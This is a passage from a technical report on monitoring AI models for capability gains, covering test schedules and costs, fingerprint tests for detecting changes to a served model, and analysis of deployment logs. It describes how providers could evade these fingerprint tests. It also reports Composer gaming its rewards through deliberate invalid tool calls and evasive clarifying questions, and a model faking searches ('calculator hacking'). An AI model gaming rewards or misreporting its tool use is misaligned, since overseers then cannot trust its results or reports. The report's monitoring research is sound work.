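| 25% | 21.5 days | 5.0 days |
| 30% | 3.0 days | 3.5 days |
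| 40% | 0.6 days | 3.5 days |

Small daily tests are better for detecting large gains, and the weekly test is much better for detecting the smallest one. A series of k small tests detects a gain sooner on average than one large test that never misses if each small test has a power above 2/(k + 1). For daily against weekly testing, the required power is 25%. With the CUSUM described earlier, the daily tests would detect the rise to 25% after about nine days.

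### A schedule for a model that changes several times a day

Chan argues that current evaluations are too expensive to run continually and calls for ones cheap and fast enough to run often. No single test can be both cheap enough to run on every checkpoint and thorough enough to determine whether a model is dangerous. A developer who ships 144 checkpoints a month can instead run several tests in order of increasing cost, using each result to decide whether the next test is necessary.

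| Test | Size and timing | What triggers the next step | Attempts a year | Cost a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint check | 5 easy tasks and 20 that the baseline practically never solves, at every checkpoint | CodeBot solves any of the 20 | 43,200 | $153,800 |
| Daily canary | 100 tasks | The CUSUM reaches its limit, or CodeBot solves 30 tasks both in a run and in its repeat | 36,500 | $129,900 |
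| Weekly test | 500 tasks, compared with the baseline's results on the same tasks | A rise at the 5% level that a second set of tasks confirms | 26,000 | $92,600 |
| Full evaluation | Three weeks of specialists' work, after a confirmed alarm and at least every six months | Stronger safeguards, if the specialists find they are needed | – | $180,000 |

The checkpoint check reveals a broken test or a sudden jump within hours. The daily canary detects gains of about 10 points, and the weekly test detects gains of about 5. Without the second set of tasks, the weekly test would raise two or three false alarms a year. The full evaluation takes place every six months even if every score is flat, because the more frequent tests may have stopped tracking the capability. A developer that runs someone else's model and doesn't know when it changes can use fingerprint tests, which check only whether the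 model is still the same, to decide when to run the other tests.

The costs depend on how much text each attempt uses. The table is based on attempts that each read 2 million tokens, 1.9 million of them from a cache of text the model has already processed, and write 50,000. In late November 2026, OpenAI charged business customers $8 per million new input tokens for GPT-6.2 Astra, $0.40 per million cached tokens and $40 per million output tokens. At those prices, each attempt costs $3.56, the figure used in the table. The same attempt costs $3.18 at the prices in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, $0.89 with the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol and about $0.05 with GPT-6 Luna. A developer testing its own model would probably spend less, because it pays for computing time rather than list prices.

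Real agent tests cost about as much. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) reports that the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public comparison of AI agents, spent about $40,000 on 21,730 attempts, or $1.84 each. Running everything eight times for reliability would have cost about $320,000. In another project, the cost of identical tasks varied 33-fold between set-ups, so a developer should measure its own costs before setting a test schedule.

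Batch processing and smaller test sets both lower costs, but they suit single questions better than agent tests. Anthropic charges half price for batch processing, which returns answers later. This is fine for single questions but awkward for an agent that needs a reply before its next step. According to Hugging Face, ordinary question sets can shrink by a factor of 100 to 200 and still rank models in nearly the same order, while agent tests shrink only by a factor of 2 to 3.5. The method for shrinking agent tests keeps the tasks that past models solved 30 to 70% of the time, so it would remove the 20 hard tasks that the checkpoint check depends on.

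Each full evaluation would cost $90,000, excluding computing, for five specialists working three weeks at an assumed wage of $150 an hour. The whole schedule would then cost about $556,000 a year for one capability and about $5.6 million for ten such capabilities. The talk *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence* similarly estimated that thorough and timely evaluation of new capabilities might cost millions of dollars a year.

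All this assumes that a program can score the attempts. A program can check whether an exploit works, but experts may have to read a plan for a laboratory procedure. The software-testing company ContextQA quotes $5 to $50 per item for human review, a rough figure from a trade publication. At that price, scoring the 105,700 yearly attempts by hand would cost between $0.5 million and $5.3 million.

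### Choosing questions adaptively

One way to cut testing costs is to ask only the questions likely to be informative. Hsu and Shekhar use earlier models' results on a fixed set of questions to predict the new model's chance of answering each one correctly. After every answer, they update the predictions and an interval for the model's overall score. They then choose a question that should quickly rule out the values at the two ends of the interval. The evaluator can stop once the interval is narrow enough, and in theory the interval's error guarantee holds even if the predictions are poor.

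They tried several versions of this on sets of 500 questions with simulated new models, some similar to the earlier models and some not. No rule for choosing questions was best everywhere, and with the betting-based intervals, picking at random was competitive in all five practical settings. One reason is that a method that favors some questions must give extra weight to results from those it seldom picks. A single surprising result could then cause a large loss, so the method can make only small bets and gathers evidence slowly. Poor predictions also slow it down.

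For CodeBot, the predictions would come from its own earlier checkpoints and would usually be good, but they would be worst just after an unusual gain, when a quick answer matters most. The software also checks only a grid of possible scores, and Hsu and Shekhar warn that this does not strictly guarantee the error rate. Random selection with a rule for stopping early therefore seems the better default for now.

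### Choosing which answers experts label

The savings can be larger when the main expense is expert judgement. Zhou and colleagues' three-verdict method, SOLD, compares an old and a new version on a pool of prompts. Each prompt's outcome is 1 if only the new version answers correctly, −1 if only the old one does, and 0 otherwise. A judge model first estimates the probabilities of these outcomes for every prompt. Experts then label one prompt at a time, and SOLD uses their labels to correct the judge's average, stopping when the evidence is conclusive.

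Neyman allocation, a standard method, concentrates expert labels on prompts where the judge is unsure. SOLD also labels some prompts where the judge is confident, because an error on a rarely labelled prompt counts heavily in the estimate. Suppose the judge gives a 99% probability that only the new version is right and splits the rest equally between the other two outcomes. Its predicted average outcome is then 0.985. If the expert's label is −1, the prediction was too high by almost 2. To keep the estimate unbiased, the method divides this error by the prompt's labelling rate relative to the average. If the prompt is labelled a tenth as often as average, the error counts as almost 20.

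As in the other betting tests, the wealth must never fall below zero. The possible error of 20 limits the bet to about 0.05, even if that error never occurs. Labelling the prompt at the average rate would allow a bet of about 0.5, so the evidence could grow much faster. SOLD therefore labels each prompt at a rate at least proportional to how far its outcome could fall below the prediction.

In simulations with pools of 3,000 prompts, SOLD needed 23 to 159 labels per decision when the two versions gave the same answer to 85% of prompts, and 128 to 1,535 when they disagreed on every prompt. The table shows how many labels other methods needed on average, as a multiple of SOLD's. The second column covers real updates of open models, tested on the multiple-choice exam MMLU-Pro.

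| Method | Simulations | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Random prompts, no judge | 2.45 | 5.41 |
| Random prompts, with the judge's estimates corrected by the labels | 1.16 | 1.36 |
| Neyman allocation | 6.49 | 9.47 |

Most of the saving comes from using the judge, and choosing prompts carefully adds a smaller amount. A developer who finds SOLD too complicated could label random prompts, keep the judge's correction and still get most of the saving. Neyman allocation did worse than ignoring the judge.

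The MMLU-Pro result probably overstates the method's benefit, because the judge was Claude Opus 5.5 and the models it judged were much weaker. Zhou and colleagues cite a 2025 finding by Dorner and colleagues that such corrections save at most half the labels if the judge is no more accurate than the model under test, which could easily be the case when a developer monitors its most capable model. In the simulations, badly overconfident judges nearly doubled the number of labels unless SOLD adjusted their probabilities as labels came in. When the true change was very close to the tolerance, no method could save much, because labelling every prompt on which the versions differed took only about twice as many labels as SOLD.

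### Weighing a missed gain against a false alarm

The 5% significance level and 80% power are conventions from scientific research, and there is no particular reason to use them when testing for dangerous capabilities. Let F be the loss from responding to a false alarm, M the expected loss from leaving a real gain alone until a later test catches it, and q the probability, given the results so far, that the gain is real. Responding is worthwhile if qM is greater than (1 − q)F, or equivalently, if q exceeds F/(F + M). If M is 99 times F, any probability above 1% justifies responding.

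F depends on what the alarm triggers. When CodeBot solves one of the 20 hard tasks in the checkpoint check, the alarm triggers a 100-task run costing $356, which is cheap enough that the alarm should be sensitive. An unchanged model would cause about 34 of these runs a year, at a total cost of about $12,000. Waiting for two solved tasks would nearly eliminate these runs, but it would lower the chance of catching a checkpoint that solves 10% of the hard tasks from 88% to 61%.

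Each alarm that calls in specialists costs $90,000. Raising the CUSUM limit from 13 to 15 lowers the expected number of false alarms from 0.59 to 0.19 a year, which saves about $36,000 a year. It also delays the detection of a rise to 30% by 0.4 days. If such a rise happens once every two years, the delay adds an average of 0.2 days of undetected gain a year, so the higher limit is better unless a day of undetected gain costs more than about $180,000.

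For an incident costing $1 billion, this corresponds to a chance of about 1 in 5,600 per day that someone uses the undetected gain to cause one. Nobody can measure that chance precisely, but CodeBot's distance from the danger threshold gives some idea of it. If its success rate is 30%, a skilled outsider's 10-point advantage would raise it to only 40%, well below the threshold of 55%, so the higher limit looks reasonable. At 45%, that outsider could already reach the threshold, so the developer should choose the more sensitive alarm.

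## Detecting that the served model has changed at all

CodeBot's developer knows when each update ships and can afford $356 for a canary run. An outside auditor usually has less money and may never hear of the update. Fingerprint tests, which are much cheaper, record how a model answers a few fixed prompts and later check whether its answers still follow the same pattern. The cheapest test costs less than a dollar a year to run every hour, but it cannot measure the model's capabilities.

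### Who needs to know

A service can change while the model's name stays the same. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, call a safety claim "unbound" if nobody can later work out which system it described. A regulator who relies on such a claim must either repeat the audit on a fixed schedule, whether or not anything has changed, or treat the certificate as doubtful.

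Researchers and customers need to know whether the model they are using has changed. In April 2025, an OpenAI update made GPT-4o excessively agreeable, and the company withdrew it within four days. The model's name stayed the same throughout, so researchers who had tested it days earlier couldn't tell whether their findings still applied. Developers also need to check for changes, because a serving fault can give users something other than the evaluated model. A company that publishes its model's weights may also want to know whether other firms host them unaltered.

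Labels from the provider vary too much to show when a model needs retesting. OpenAI has attached a "system fingerprint" to some responses, which is supposed to identify the configuration that produced them. Ristea and Mavroudis collected 69,600 of these labels from six model names between March and May 2026, always with the same prompt and settings. The steadiest model, a GPT-4o version dated May 2024, returned 37 different labels, and the most common one appeared in only 18.8% of responses. An auditor who repeated an evaluation at every new label would have run it 223 times for GPT-4.1. OpenAI now marks the field as deprecated.

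### Log-probability tracking

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token before it chooses one. Some services return the logarithms of the highest probabilities along with the text. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, use these numbers to detect changes:

1. The tester sends a prompt consisting of the letter "x" and requests one token of output, with the log probabilities of the likeliest tokens. Providers return between 5 and 20 of them.
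2. The tester repeats the request, for example ten times. The numbers vary slightly even if the model is the same, because the server processes each request alongside other people's and may use different hardware each time.
3. The tester averages each token's log probability over the ten responses. If a token is missing from one response, the lowest value in that response takes its place, since the true value cannot be higher.
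4. Later, the tester collects ten new responses and calculates the average distance between the old and new averages.
5. The tester pools all twenty responses, splits them at random into two groups of ten and calculates the distance again, many times over. The share of random splits with a distance at least as large as the real one is the p-value. A small p-value is evidence of a change.

With n tokens, whose average log probabilities are a<sub>i</sub> before and b<sub>i</sub> after, the distance is

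S = (|a<sub>1</sub> − b<sub>1</sub>| + … + |a<sub>n</sub> − b<sub>n</sub>|) / n

Suppose three tokens had averages of −0.7, −1.2 and −2.5 last month and have −0.8, −1.1 and −2.9 now. The differences are 0.1, 0.1 and 0.4, so S is 0.2. If only 3 of 1,000 random splits give 0.2 or more, the p-value is 0.003.

A prompt of just the letter "x" can reveal training on, say, medical questions, because fine-tuning usually moves all the weights a little, which also shifts the answers to unrelated prompts. Longer prompts improved detection by only about one percentage point.

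### Small changes in the laboratory and on live services

To measure how small a change the method can detect, Chauvin and colleagues built a benchmark called TinyChange. It makes 58 variants of a model by fine-tuning it, deleting some of its weights or adding random noise to them. They applied it to five open models with 0.5 to 8 billion weights, which gave 290 variants.

They compared their method with two others. One scores the model on 100 algebra questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. The other, from *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024), compares whole passages of generated text. The detection score below is the probability that comparing an altered model with the original gives a larger distance than comparing the original with itself. Guessing would score 0.5.

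| Method | Detection score | Yearly cost of hourly sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability tracking | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| Algebra questions | 0.878 | $332 |
| Model Equality Testing | 0.670 | $146 |

The confidence intervals of the first two scores overlap, so the clear advantage over the algebra questions is the lower cost. The $0.14 covers one request an hour, so collecting ten new responses takes ten hours.

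Log-probability tracking could detect a single step of ordinary fine-tuning on one conversation. It was much worse at detecting LoRA fine-tuning, which trains only a small set of added weights. In the smallest model, 256 steps of LoRA moved the weights only about as far as one step of ordinary fine-tuning.

Chauvin and colleagues also monitored 189 live endpoints (points of access to a model at a particular provider) every hour for more than four months. A 5% limit on the p-value would have caused about 438 false alarms a year at each unchanged endpoint, so they used a much stricter rule. They compared each set of 24 responses with the previous 24, and raised an alarm only if S was above 1 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. An S of 1 means that the tokens' probabilities have typically changed by a factor of about 2.7, so this rule would probably miss many of the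 small changes in TinyChange.

It found 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. All but three affected models with openly available weights, and none affected OpenAI's 19 endpoints. When the researchers asked some of the providers about earlier suspected changes, Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, though Nebius said it made changes regularly. xAI and Fireworks did not reply. Without confirmation, nobody knows how many of the 37 were real or how many changes the rule missed.

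### Tests without log probabilities

Chauvin and colleagues found that only 23% of the endpoints they could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned log probabilities. Detection methods that don't need log probabilities use only the generated text.

Model Equality Testing was an early general method. The tester collects about ten responses to each of 25 prompts from both a reference model and the service, then compares the texts position by position. The test raises an alarm if texts from different sources differ more than texts from the same source. It detected a range of alterations with a median power of 77.4%. In the summer of 2024, it flagged 11 of 31 commercial endpoints for Meta's Llama models, at less than $1 per audit. *You've Changed* (Dima, Foulds and colleagues, 2025) instead compared features such as sentiment and range of vocabulary, but it used 2,000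 fictional reviews generated by each OpenAI model.

A provider could spot an auditor who sends the same prompt ten times. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that avoids this by sending 100 ordinary user questions once each. The tester also generates 100 answers to every question on a trusted local copy of the model. The tester then scores all the answers by how probable their words are under the local copy, and ranks the service's answer against the 100 local ones. If the service runs the same model, every rank is equally likely, so an excess of ranks in one part of the range indicates a different model.

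The rank test detected hidden instructions that weaken a model's safety training, and it usually outperformed Model Equality Testing. It also detected LoRA fine-tuning within the first pass through 500 training examples. The learning rate was 100 times higher than in TinyChange, so LoRA is hard to detect mainly when the training is light. The test could not detect 8-bit quantization, which stores the weights less precisely to save money, in two of the three models. It requires a local copy of the model, so outsiders can use it only on open-weight models, but a developer could use it to check its own model wherever another company hosts it.

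*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer method that needs neither log probabilities nor a local copy. It uses "border inputs", prompts for which two tokens are almost tied as the most likely answer. At temperature zero, the model should always choose the most likely token, but small variations in the server's arithmetic change which of the two that is, so repeated requests return both. Even a slight change in the weights can break the tie, and then only one of the two answers appears.

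The tester tries many one-token prompts three times each and keeps five that give more than one answer. After recording 50 reference answers to each, the tester collects three new ones at every check. If a prompt has two equally likely answers, its three new answers will all match a quarter of the time by chance, but this will happen for all five such prompts in only about one check in 1,000.

On TinyChange, this time with nine models, the method reached a detection score of 0.9 for $2.20 a year. The next-best text-only method scored 0.61 at that price. The researchers found border inputs on 73 to 78% of 131 endpoints, depending on how thoroughly they searched. They then monitored 53 endpoints for 23 days and detected eight lasting changes. One matched a public notice from the host Together AI, which had redirected requests for a small Mistral model to an entirely different model. The method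 failed on two endpoints with hidden reasoning because the tester could not see the model's first token.

### How a provider could defeat them

| Method | What the tester needs | How a provider could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability tracking | Log probabilities | Stop returning them, or answer the one-letter prompt from the old model |
| Model Equality Testing | Text, and a reference sample | Recognise the repeated prompts and answer them from the old model |
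| Rank-based test | Text, and a trusted local copy | Divert questions likely to produce unusual ranks |
| Border inputs | The first token at temperature zero | Hide the reasoning, or recognise the repeated prompts |

Zhu and colleagues did not test their method against a provider that knew how it worked. *Ventor-QTest* (2026) points out that a provider can easily evade a fixed, public set of prompts by looking up each request in the list and sending any matches to the faithful model. Ristea and Mavroudis propose keeping a second set of prompts private and replacing it from time to time. If the private prompts show a change and the public ones do not, the provider may have adapted to the public set.

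Secrecy does not help much if the new version serves only a small share of requests. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) calls this dilution. It need not be dishonest, since a canary release also sends only a small share of requests to the new version. If that share is 1%, ten test requests have about a 10% chance of reaching the new version.

Cryptographic attestation would be harder to cheat. The provider would run the model on protected hardware that signs each output with a key tied to the exact weights and settings. Ristea and Mavroudis think this suits high-stakes regulation, but it requires the provider's cooperation and infrastructure that does not yet exist for commercial AI services.

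### A different output is not a greater capability

Fingerprint tests detect differences, most of which have nothing to do with dangerous capabilities. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes Stability Monitor, which sends 800 short requests every few hours and adds up the evidence with e-values, the quantities behind the e-processes described earlier. In December 2025 it raised an alarm for a model hosted by Parasail, and the company confirmed that it had switched hardware suppliers after a machine failed. A month earlier, the same model had set off an alarm at nearly every check when hosted by DeepInfra, but none when hosted by its maker, Moonshot.

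A missing space can be enough to make a test report that a model has changed. When Zhu and colleagues tried Model Equality Testing on a Mistral model hosted by Hugging Face, it raised an alarm every time because the service left out the space at the start of each response. Once they restored the space, the alarm rate fell to 21%.

The size of the difference is not a good guide either. Gao and colleagues found that the distance between two endpoints explained 39% of the variation in the size of the gap between their accuracies on programming problems. The distance also does not show which endpoint is better. Some pairs were far apart although both endpoints failed nearly every problem, one with plausible but incorrect code and the other with gibberish.

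A model can also become more capable without its fingerprint changing. If CodeBot's developer let it think for longer, it might solve harder tasks while the probabilities for the first token after "x" stayed the same. The table gives the likely results of five changes to CodeBot.

| Change | Fingerprint alarm | More capable of writing exploits |
|---|---|---|
| New graphics chips | Likely | No |
| Friendlier instructions | Likely | Probably not |
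| Retraining on security researchers' conversations | Likely | Possibly |
| Longer thinking time | Possibly not | Possibly |
| An attack procedure saved in one user's memory | No | Yes, for that user |

### From a fingerprint alarm to the canary test

Chauvin and colleagues recommend their log-probability method as a first check that triggers closer investigation. An auditor of CodeBot would therefore run the canary test after each fingerprint alarm. At 0.86 alarms a year and $356 a run, this costs about $300 a year, compared with $129,900 for running the canary daily. Adding a monthly canary run, to catch gains that leave the fingerprint unchanged, would bring the total to about $4,600.

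The auditor has to collect reference data while the evaluated version is still available, because an outsider usually can't rerun it later. Ten canary runs to set the baseline would cost $3,560. The auditor should also keep that version's fingerprint as a fixed reference, unlike Stability Monitor, which replaces its reference with the latest fingerprint after each alarm.

This arrangement works only if changes are rare. A model that gets new weights every five hours, as Composer does at its fastest, would set off a daily fingerprint test every day, and the auditor would learn nothing from the alarm. The live rule for log probabilities could instead miss changes, because constant changes would raise the recent average and spread of S until no single change stood out. A canary test is the better choice for such a model, run on a fixed schedule or, if the developer runs it, at every checkpoint.

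An outside auditor cannot detect changes in the memories stored for other users, because the auditor's test requests come from its own account. The developer can load those memories into a test copy, but fingerprints would be little help in finding the dangerous ones, since a list of birthdays can change the outputs just as a procedure for breaking into a server can.

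## Looking for capability gains in deployment logs

Every test described so far uses tasks that somebody chose in advance. A deployment log records what users asked a system to do and how it responded, so it also covers kinds of task that nobody thought to test. Logs are also large. For a report on how people learn to use its models, Anthropic (2026) sampled a million conversations from one week in February, while CodeBot's whole testing schedule includes 105,700 attempts a year. But the tasks in a log change as users choose to do different things.

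### Five signals and how they mislead

| Signal | How the developer measures it | How it misleads |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of known difficulty | A judge model decides whether each request succeeded and estimates how long the task would take a person | Users pick tasks they expect to work, and help the model along |
| Length of unaided work | The time between a user's instruction and the moment the model stops | A better model may finish sooner, and a slow server makes any model look persistent |
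| New tool sequences | Software compares the order in which the model calls its tools with earlier logs | A new tool produces new sequences even if the model is no better |
| First success on a task type | A judge model sorts requests into types and reports a success where every earlier attempt failed | More attempts make a lucky success more likely |
| Hits on misuse filters | The share of requests or answers that automatic filters flag | Curiosity after a news story, security exercises and changes to the filter all move the count |

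The same model can look several times more capable in one log than in another. METR, which measures how long a task AI models can complete, estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeds 50% of the time on tasks that take a person 2 hours. In Anthropic's logs from November 2025, mostly of the same model, success fell to 50% at about 3.5 hours for requests sent through its API (the interface other companies' software uses) and at about 19 hours in its chat product. Users can split a long task into steps and correct the model after each one, and they tend to bring tasks they think will work. If many customers moved from the API to the chat product, the combined log would show a large gain even though the model hadn't changed.

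How long an agent works unaided is just as hard to interpret. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) tracked the length of turns in Claude Code, the company's coding agent. A turn ends when the agent finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, and this hardly changed. The 99.9th percentile, which one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026. It did not jump when new models came out, so growing trust and more ambitious tasks probably explain part of the increase. The 99.9th percentile then fell somewhat while the number of users doubled.

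A first success means little unless we know how many attempts came before it. Suppose CodeBot has always had a 1% chance, on each attempt, of breaking a certain kind of encryption software, and users asked it to do so 20 times in May and 300 times in June. It would have had an 82% chance of no successes in May and a 95% chance of at least one in June, so the extra attempts are enough to explain a first success in June.

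Anthropic had Claude rate the risk of nearly a million tool calls from its API and then grouped similar ones. One of the riskiest groups consisted of hidden code for stealing access keys. The company believes many such cases were security tests, but it can't confirm this from the logs. It also can't reliably link separate API requests into sessions, so it sees single tool calls but not the sequences they form. It can follow whole sessions only in its own product, Claude Code.

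Misuse filters mostly measure what people ask for. A filter flags a request for an exploit whether or not CodeBot then writes a working one. The share of flagged requests that CodeBot completes is more informative about capability, but that share will also rise if a new version refuses less, even if it has no new abilities.

### Telling a better model from easier requests

A log can change because the model changed, because its users changed, or because the model or its users got new tools. For example, if CodeBot receives 1,000 security requests in March and another 1,000 in June, and a large class of beginners starts using it in between, the two sets of requests may differ even if the model has not changed.

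| Type of request | March: requests | March: solved | June: requests | June: solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explain a known flaw | 300 | 270 (90%) | 600 | 540 (90%) |
| Reproduce a published exploit | 400 | 160 (40%) | 300 | 120 (40%) |
| Write a new exploit | 300 | 30 (10%) | 100 | 10 (10%) |
| All | 1,000 | 460 (46%) | 1,000 | 670 (67%) |

Overall success rises by 21 points, which is nearly ten times the standard error, so no statistical test would put it down to chance. Yet CodeBot solves exactly the same share of each type as before. The developer can correct the total by applying June's success rates to March's mix of requests:

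0.3 × 90% + 0.4 × 40% + 0.3 × 10% = 46%

The same correction can reveal a gain that the overall success rate hides. Suppose CodeBot really improves and now solves 30% of the requests for new exploits. Users hear about it, and soon 60% of requests are for new exploits, 30% are for published exploits and only 10% are for explanations. Overall success falls to 39%. With March's mix of requests it would be 52%, and comparing only the requests for new exploits shows the full gain of 20 percentage points.

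This works only if the types are narrow enough, because June's beginners may also bring easier flaws within each type. But narrow types contain few requests. Detecting a rise from 10% to 15% takes about 540 requests in each period, and June had only 100 requests for new exploits.

Anthropic made a correction of this kind when it studied whether experienced users get more out of Claude. People who had signed up at least six months earlier had successful conversations about 5 percentage points more often than newer users. The gap was about 3 points when Anthropic compared the two groups within narrowly defined tasks, and about 4 when it also accounted for the model, the purpose and the country. The remaining gap may exist because users improve with practice or because disappointed users leave. In either case, a log's success rate can rise within every task type because the average user has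 become better at using the model.

New tools can also raise the success rate within every type of task. CodeBot's developer should therefore store the version of the weights, instructions and tools with each request. If the developer itself added the debugger, the alarm is correct because the served system has become more capable, but the gain did not come from the weights. A product's design can also change what counts as a task. Claude Code splits coding work into smaller API calls, which Anthropic's analysis labels as distinct tasks.

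### Replaying old requests and splitting live traffic

The developer can remove the effect of changing users by running the old and new versions on the same sample of past requests. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) tested a form of replay at OpenAI on releases in the GPT-5 series. They took random conversations with an earlier model, removed identifying details, cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages and had the new model write the next reply. Judge models then counted instances of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as deceiving the user about tool use. After the release, the researchers compared the predicted rates with those in real conversations.

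When the real rate of a misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, replay predicted the direction correctly 84% of the time. For the kinds of misbehaviour that OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts also covers, replay was right 92% of the time, compared with 54% for the difficult prompts. Replay did less well when rates had changed little. For GPT-5.4, it beat a guess of no change in only 11 of the 20 categories.

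These rates are propensities, but the prediction errors are relevant to capability monitoring too. The worst prediction for GPT-5.4 was too low by a factor of 21. It was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. Most of the largest errors arose because the replay set-up differed from the real service. With a perfect copy of the service, the largest remaining error would have been about 2.5-fold. CodeBot's developer can avoid much of this problem by replaying the requests on both versions in the same set-up, rather than comparing the new version's replay with the old logs.

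Williams and colleagues also found that misbehaviour rates often varied more within one release than between two successive ones. Updates to the system prompt may explain some of this variation, but it is still a reason to distrust any raw comparison of rates before and after a release.

Coding agents' sessions are harder to replay because the agents edit files and call outside services that have since changed. The researchers had another model simulate the tools' responses. They gave it the original session, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool responses and read-only network access. A judge model then had to pick the real session from a pair containing one real and one simulated session. It picked the simulated one 49.5% of the time, close to chance. Without these aids, it picked the simulated one only 11.6% of the time.

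The developer also has to know whether a replayed task succeeded. *How we compare model quality in Cursor* (Jain, 2026) describes how Cursor takes code that its engineers kept and finds the request that produced it, which gives a real task and an accepted solution. Cursor refreshes these tasks every few months and added harder problems in May 2026, so scores are comparable only within one version of the test.

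Replayed requests are always somewhat out of date, but a developer can compare versions on current requests by randomly assigning each user to the old or the new version over the same weeks. The two groups then bring similar tasks and have similar tools, so a difference in success too large to be chance comes from the version. The developer should assign whole users rather than single requests, because otherwise a memory saved under one version could help the other. Cursor runs controlled experiments on live traffic to find the cause of a change. In one, it removed a code-search tool from its agent and found that the tool mattered most for tasks such as answering questions about large codebases.

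Splitting the traffic would give each version only about 50 of June's 100 requests for new exploits, barely enough to detect a rise from 10% to 30% with 80% power. Replaying the requests could test both versions on all 100. It also keeps a possibly more dangerous version away from real users, so it makes sense to do it first.

### A monitor that revises its guess

Replay and random assignment don't help a hospital that buys an AI service, doesn't know when the vendor updates it, and has only its own log. The monitoring-by-betting method of Zhou and colleagues (a different team from the one behind SOLD) is meant for this situation.

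A hospital could count one thing, such as how often the AI's notes contain a wrong drug dose. The count would react quickly to a change in doses and miss everything else. It could instead measure how far the notes have moved from the old average in any respect. That covers many more changes, but ordinary variation between notes easily hides a small one. Zhou and colleagues' monitor chooses what to measure as it goes along. After an initial waiting period, it repeats these steps:

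1. It guesses at which point in the stream so far something changed.
2. It trains a classifier to tell the items before that point from those after it.
3. It uses the classifier to give the next item a score between 0 and 1.
4. It bets that this score will be higher than the average score of a calibration set, which consists of items from before monitoring began.

The wealth after item t is

M<sub>t</sub> = (1 + M<sub>t−1</sub>) × (1 + 0.5 × (s<sub>t</sub> − c<sub>t</sub>))

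where s<sub>t</sub> is the new item's score and c<sub>t</sub> is the calibration set's average. If they are 0.8 and 0.4, the second factor is 1.2. The 1 in the first factor is a fresh stake at every item, so this is a restarting e-process that controls the average run length.

The calibration set provides a fair baseline because, if nothing has changed, new items score about the same as calibration items on average, whatever pattern the classifier has learned. The classifier must never train on the calibration items, because it could learn to give them low scores, which would make every new item look like a change.

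Zhou and colleagues built two monitors. One uses embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text or an image. In the other, a language model proposes yes-or-no questions about what may have changed. The team also averaged the two, and compared all three with monitors that used a fixed measure.

| Data stream | What changed | Fastest monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Restaurant reviews | The share mentioning ambience rose from 52% to 88% | Questions |
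| Bird photographs | The share with yellow bills rose from 17% to 64%, or in another test the share with white crowns from 30% to 95% | Average of both |
| Notes from a clinical scribe | The vendor updated the model | Average of both, and embeddings |

On the reviews, the language model soon came up with a question about ambience, and its monitor was only slightly slower to detect the change than one given the true difference in advance. A fixed monitor that used a written description of the right change was surprisingly slow. Even someone who correctly guesses what will change may therefore struggle to measure it well.

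The clinical scribe is software that drafts notes on patients' visits, which the clinician then edits. The vendor updated the scribe used in the rheumatology department at the University of California, San Francisco, on 25 February 2026, and disclosed only the date. The researchers used the edits from 60 days before and after the update. Every adaptive monitor detected the change substantially faster than the fixed ones. Embeddings did better than questions here because the update had changed the structure of the whole draft, but the questions were more useful to the hospital's AI team because they showed what had changed. In one run, the share of drafts with irrelevant material such as introductory sentences fell from 93% to 60%. A typical run of the question-based monitor on these notes cost $13.59.

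The researchers already knew that an update had happened. In ordinary use, clinicians editing less carefully could have set off the same alarm. CodeBot's logs also vary much more than one department's notes, and a monitor that reacts to any change would raise an alarm whenever a new class of beginners arrived. The developer could restrict the questions to what CodeBot accomplishes on security tasks, but would then miss gains elsewhere.

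### Two ways Composer gamed its rewards

Cursor retrained its coding model, Composer, on its users' reactions every few hours, and logs revealed an unwanted change. Jackson and colleagues describe two episodes.

Cursor's model Composer often has to call tools, for example to read a file. The training process originally discarded every example with an invalid tool call, so Composer learned to make invalid calls on purpose to avoid a negative reward when it was likely to fail at a task. Cursor solved the problem by counting invalid calls as failures.

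In the other episode, part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, and it learned to put off risky ones by asking the user a clarifying question, since it got no penalty for code it hadn't written. Without a fix, the rate of editing would have fallen steeply. Jackson and colleagues write that they caught the problem "through monitoring" and changed the reward. They do not say how they discovered the broken tool calls.

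Only the editing episode is therefore evidence that logs can detect a change in capability, and it was a favourable case. Coding models make edits constantly, so the rate is easy to measure and a fall shows up quickly. The cause was harder to infer, because more questions and fewer edits could also have meant that users were bringing harder tasks. Anthropic found that Claude Code asks for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest.

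Broken calls could easily mislead someone looking for capability gains. Suppose CodeBot solves 500 of 1,000 tasks, and the success rate calculated from the log excludes tasks with broken calls. If CodeBot starts to break its calls on 200 of the tasks it would have failed anyway, its success rate rises from 50% to 62.5% (500 of 800) with no gain in ability.

Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with in real use than in simulated training, because users notice when the work doesn't get done. This is plausible for faults that annoy people. But users who ask CodeBot for exploits won't complain when it gets better at writing them, so a dangerous gain would not produce the complaints that expose cheating.

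### What the logs leave out

Dangerous use is rare, so even a large sample of logs can miss it. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations, which has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of a million. People planning an attack can also hide it by dividing the work into harmless-looking requests, spreading these over several accounts, or describing it as a security exercise.

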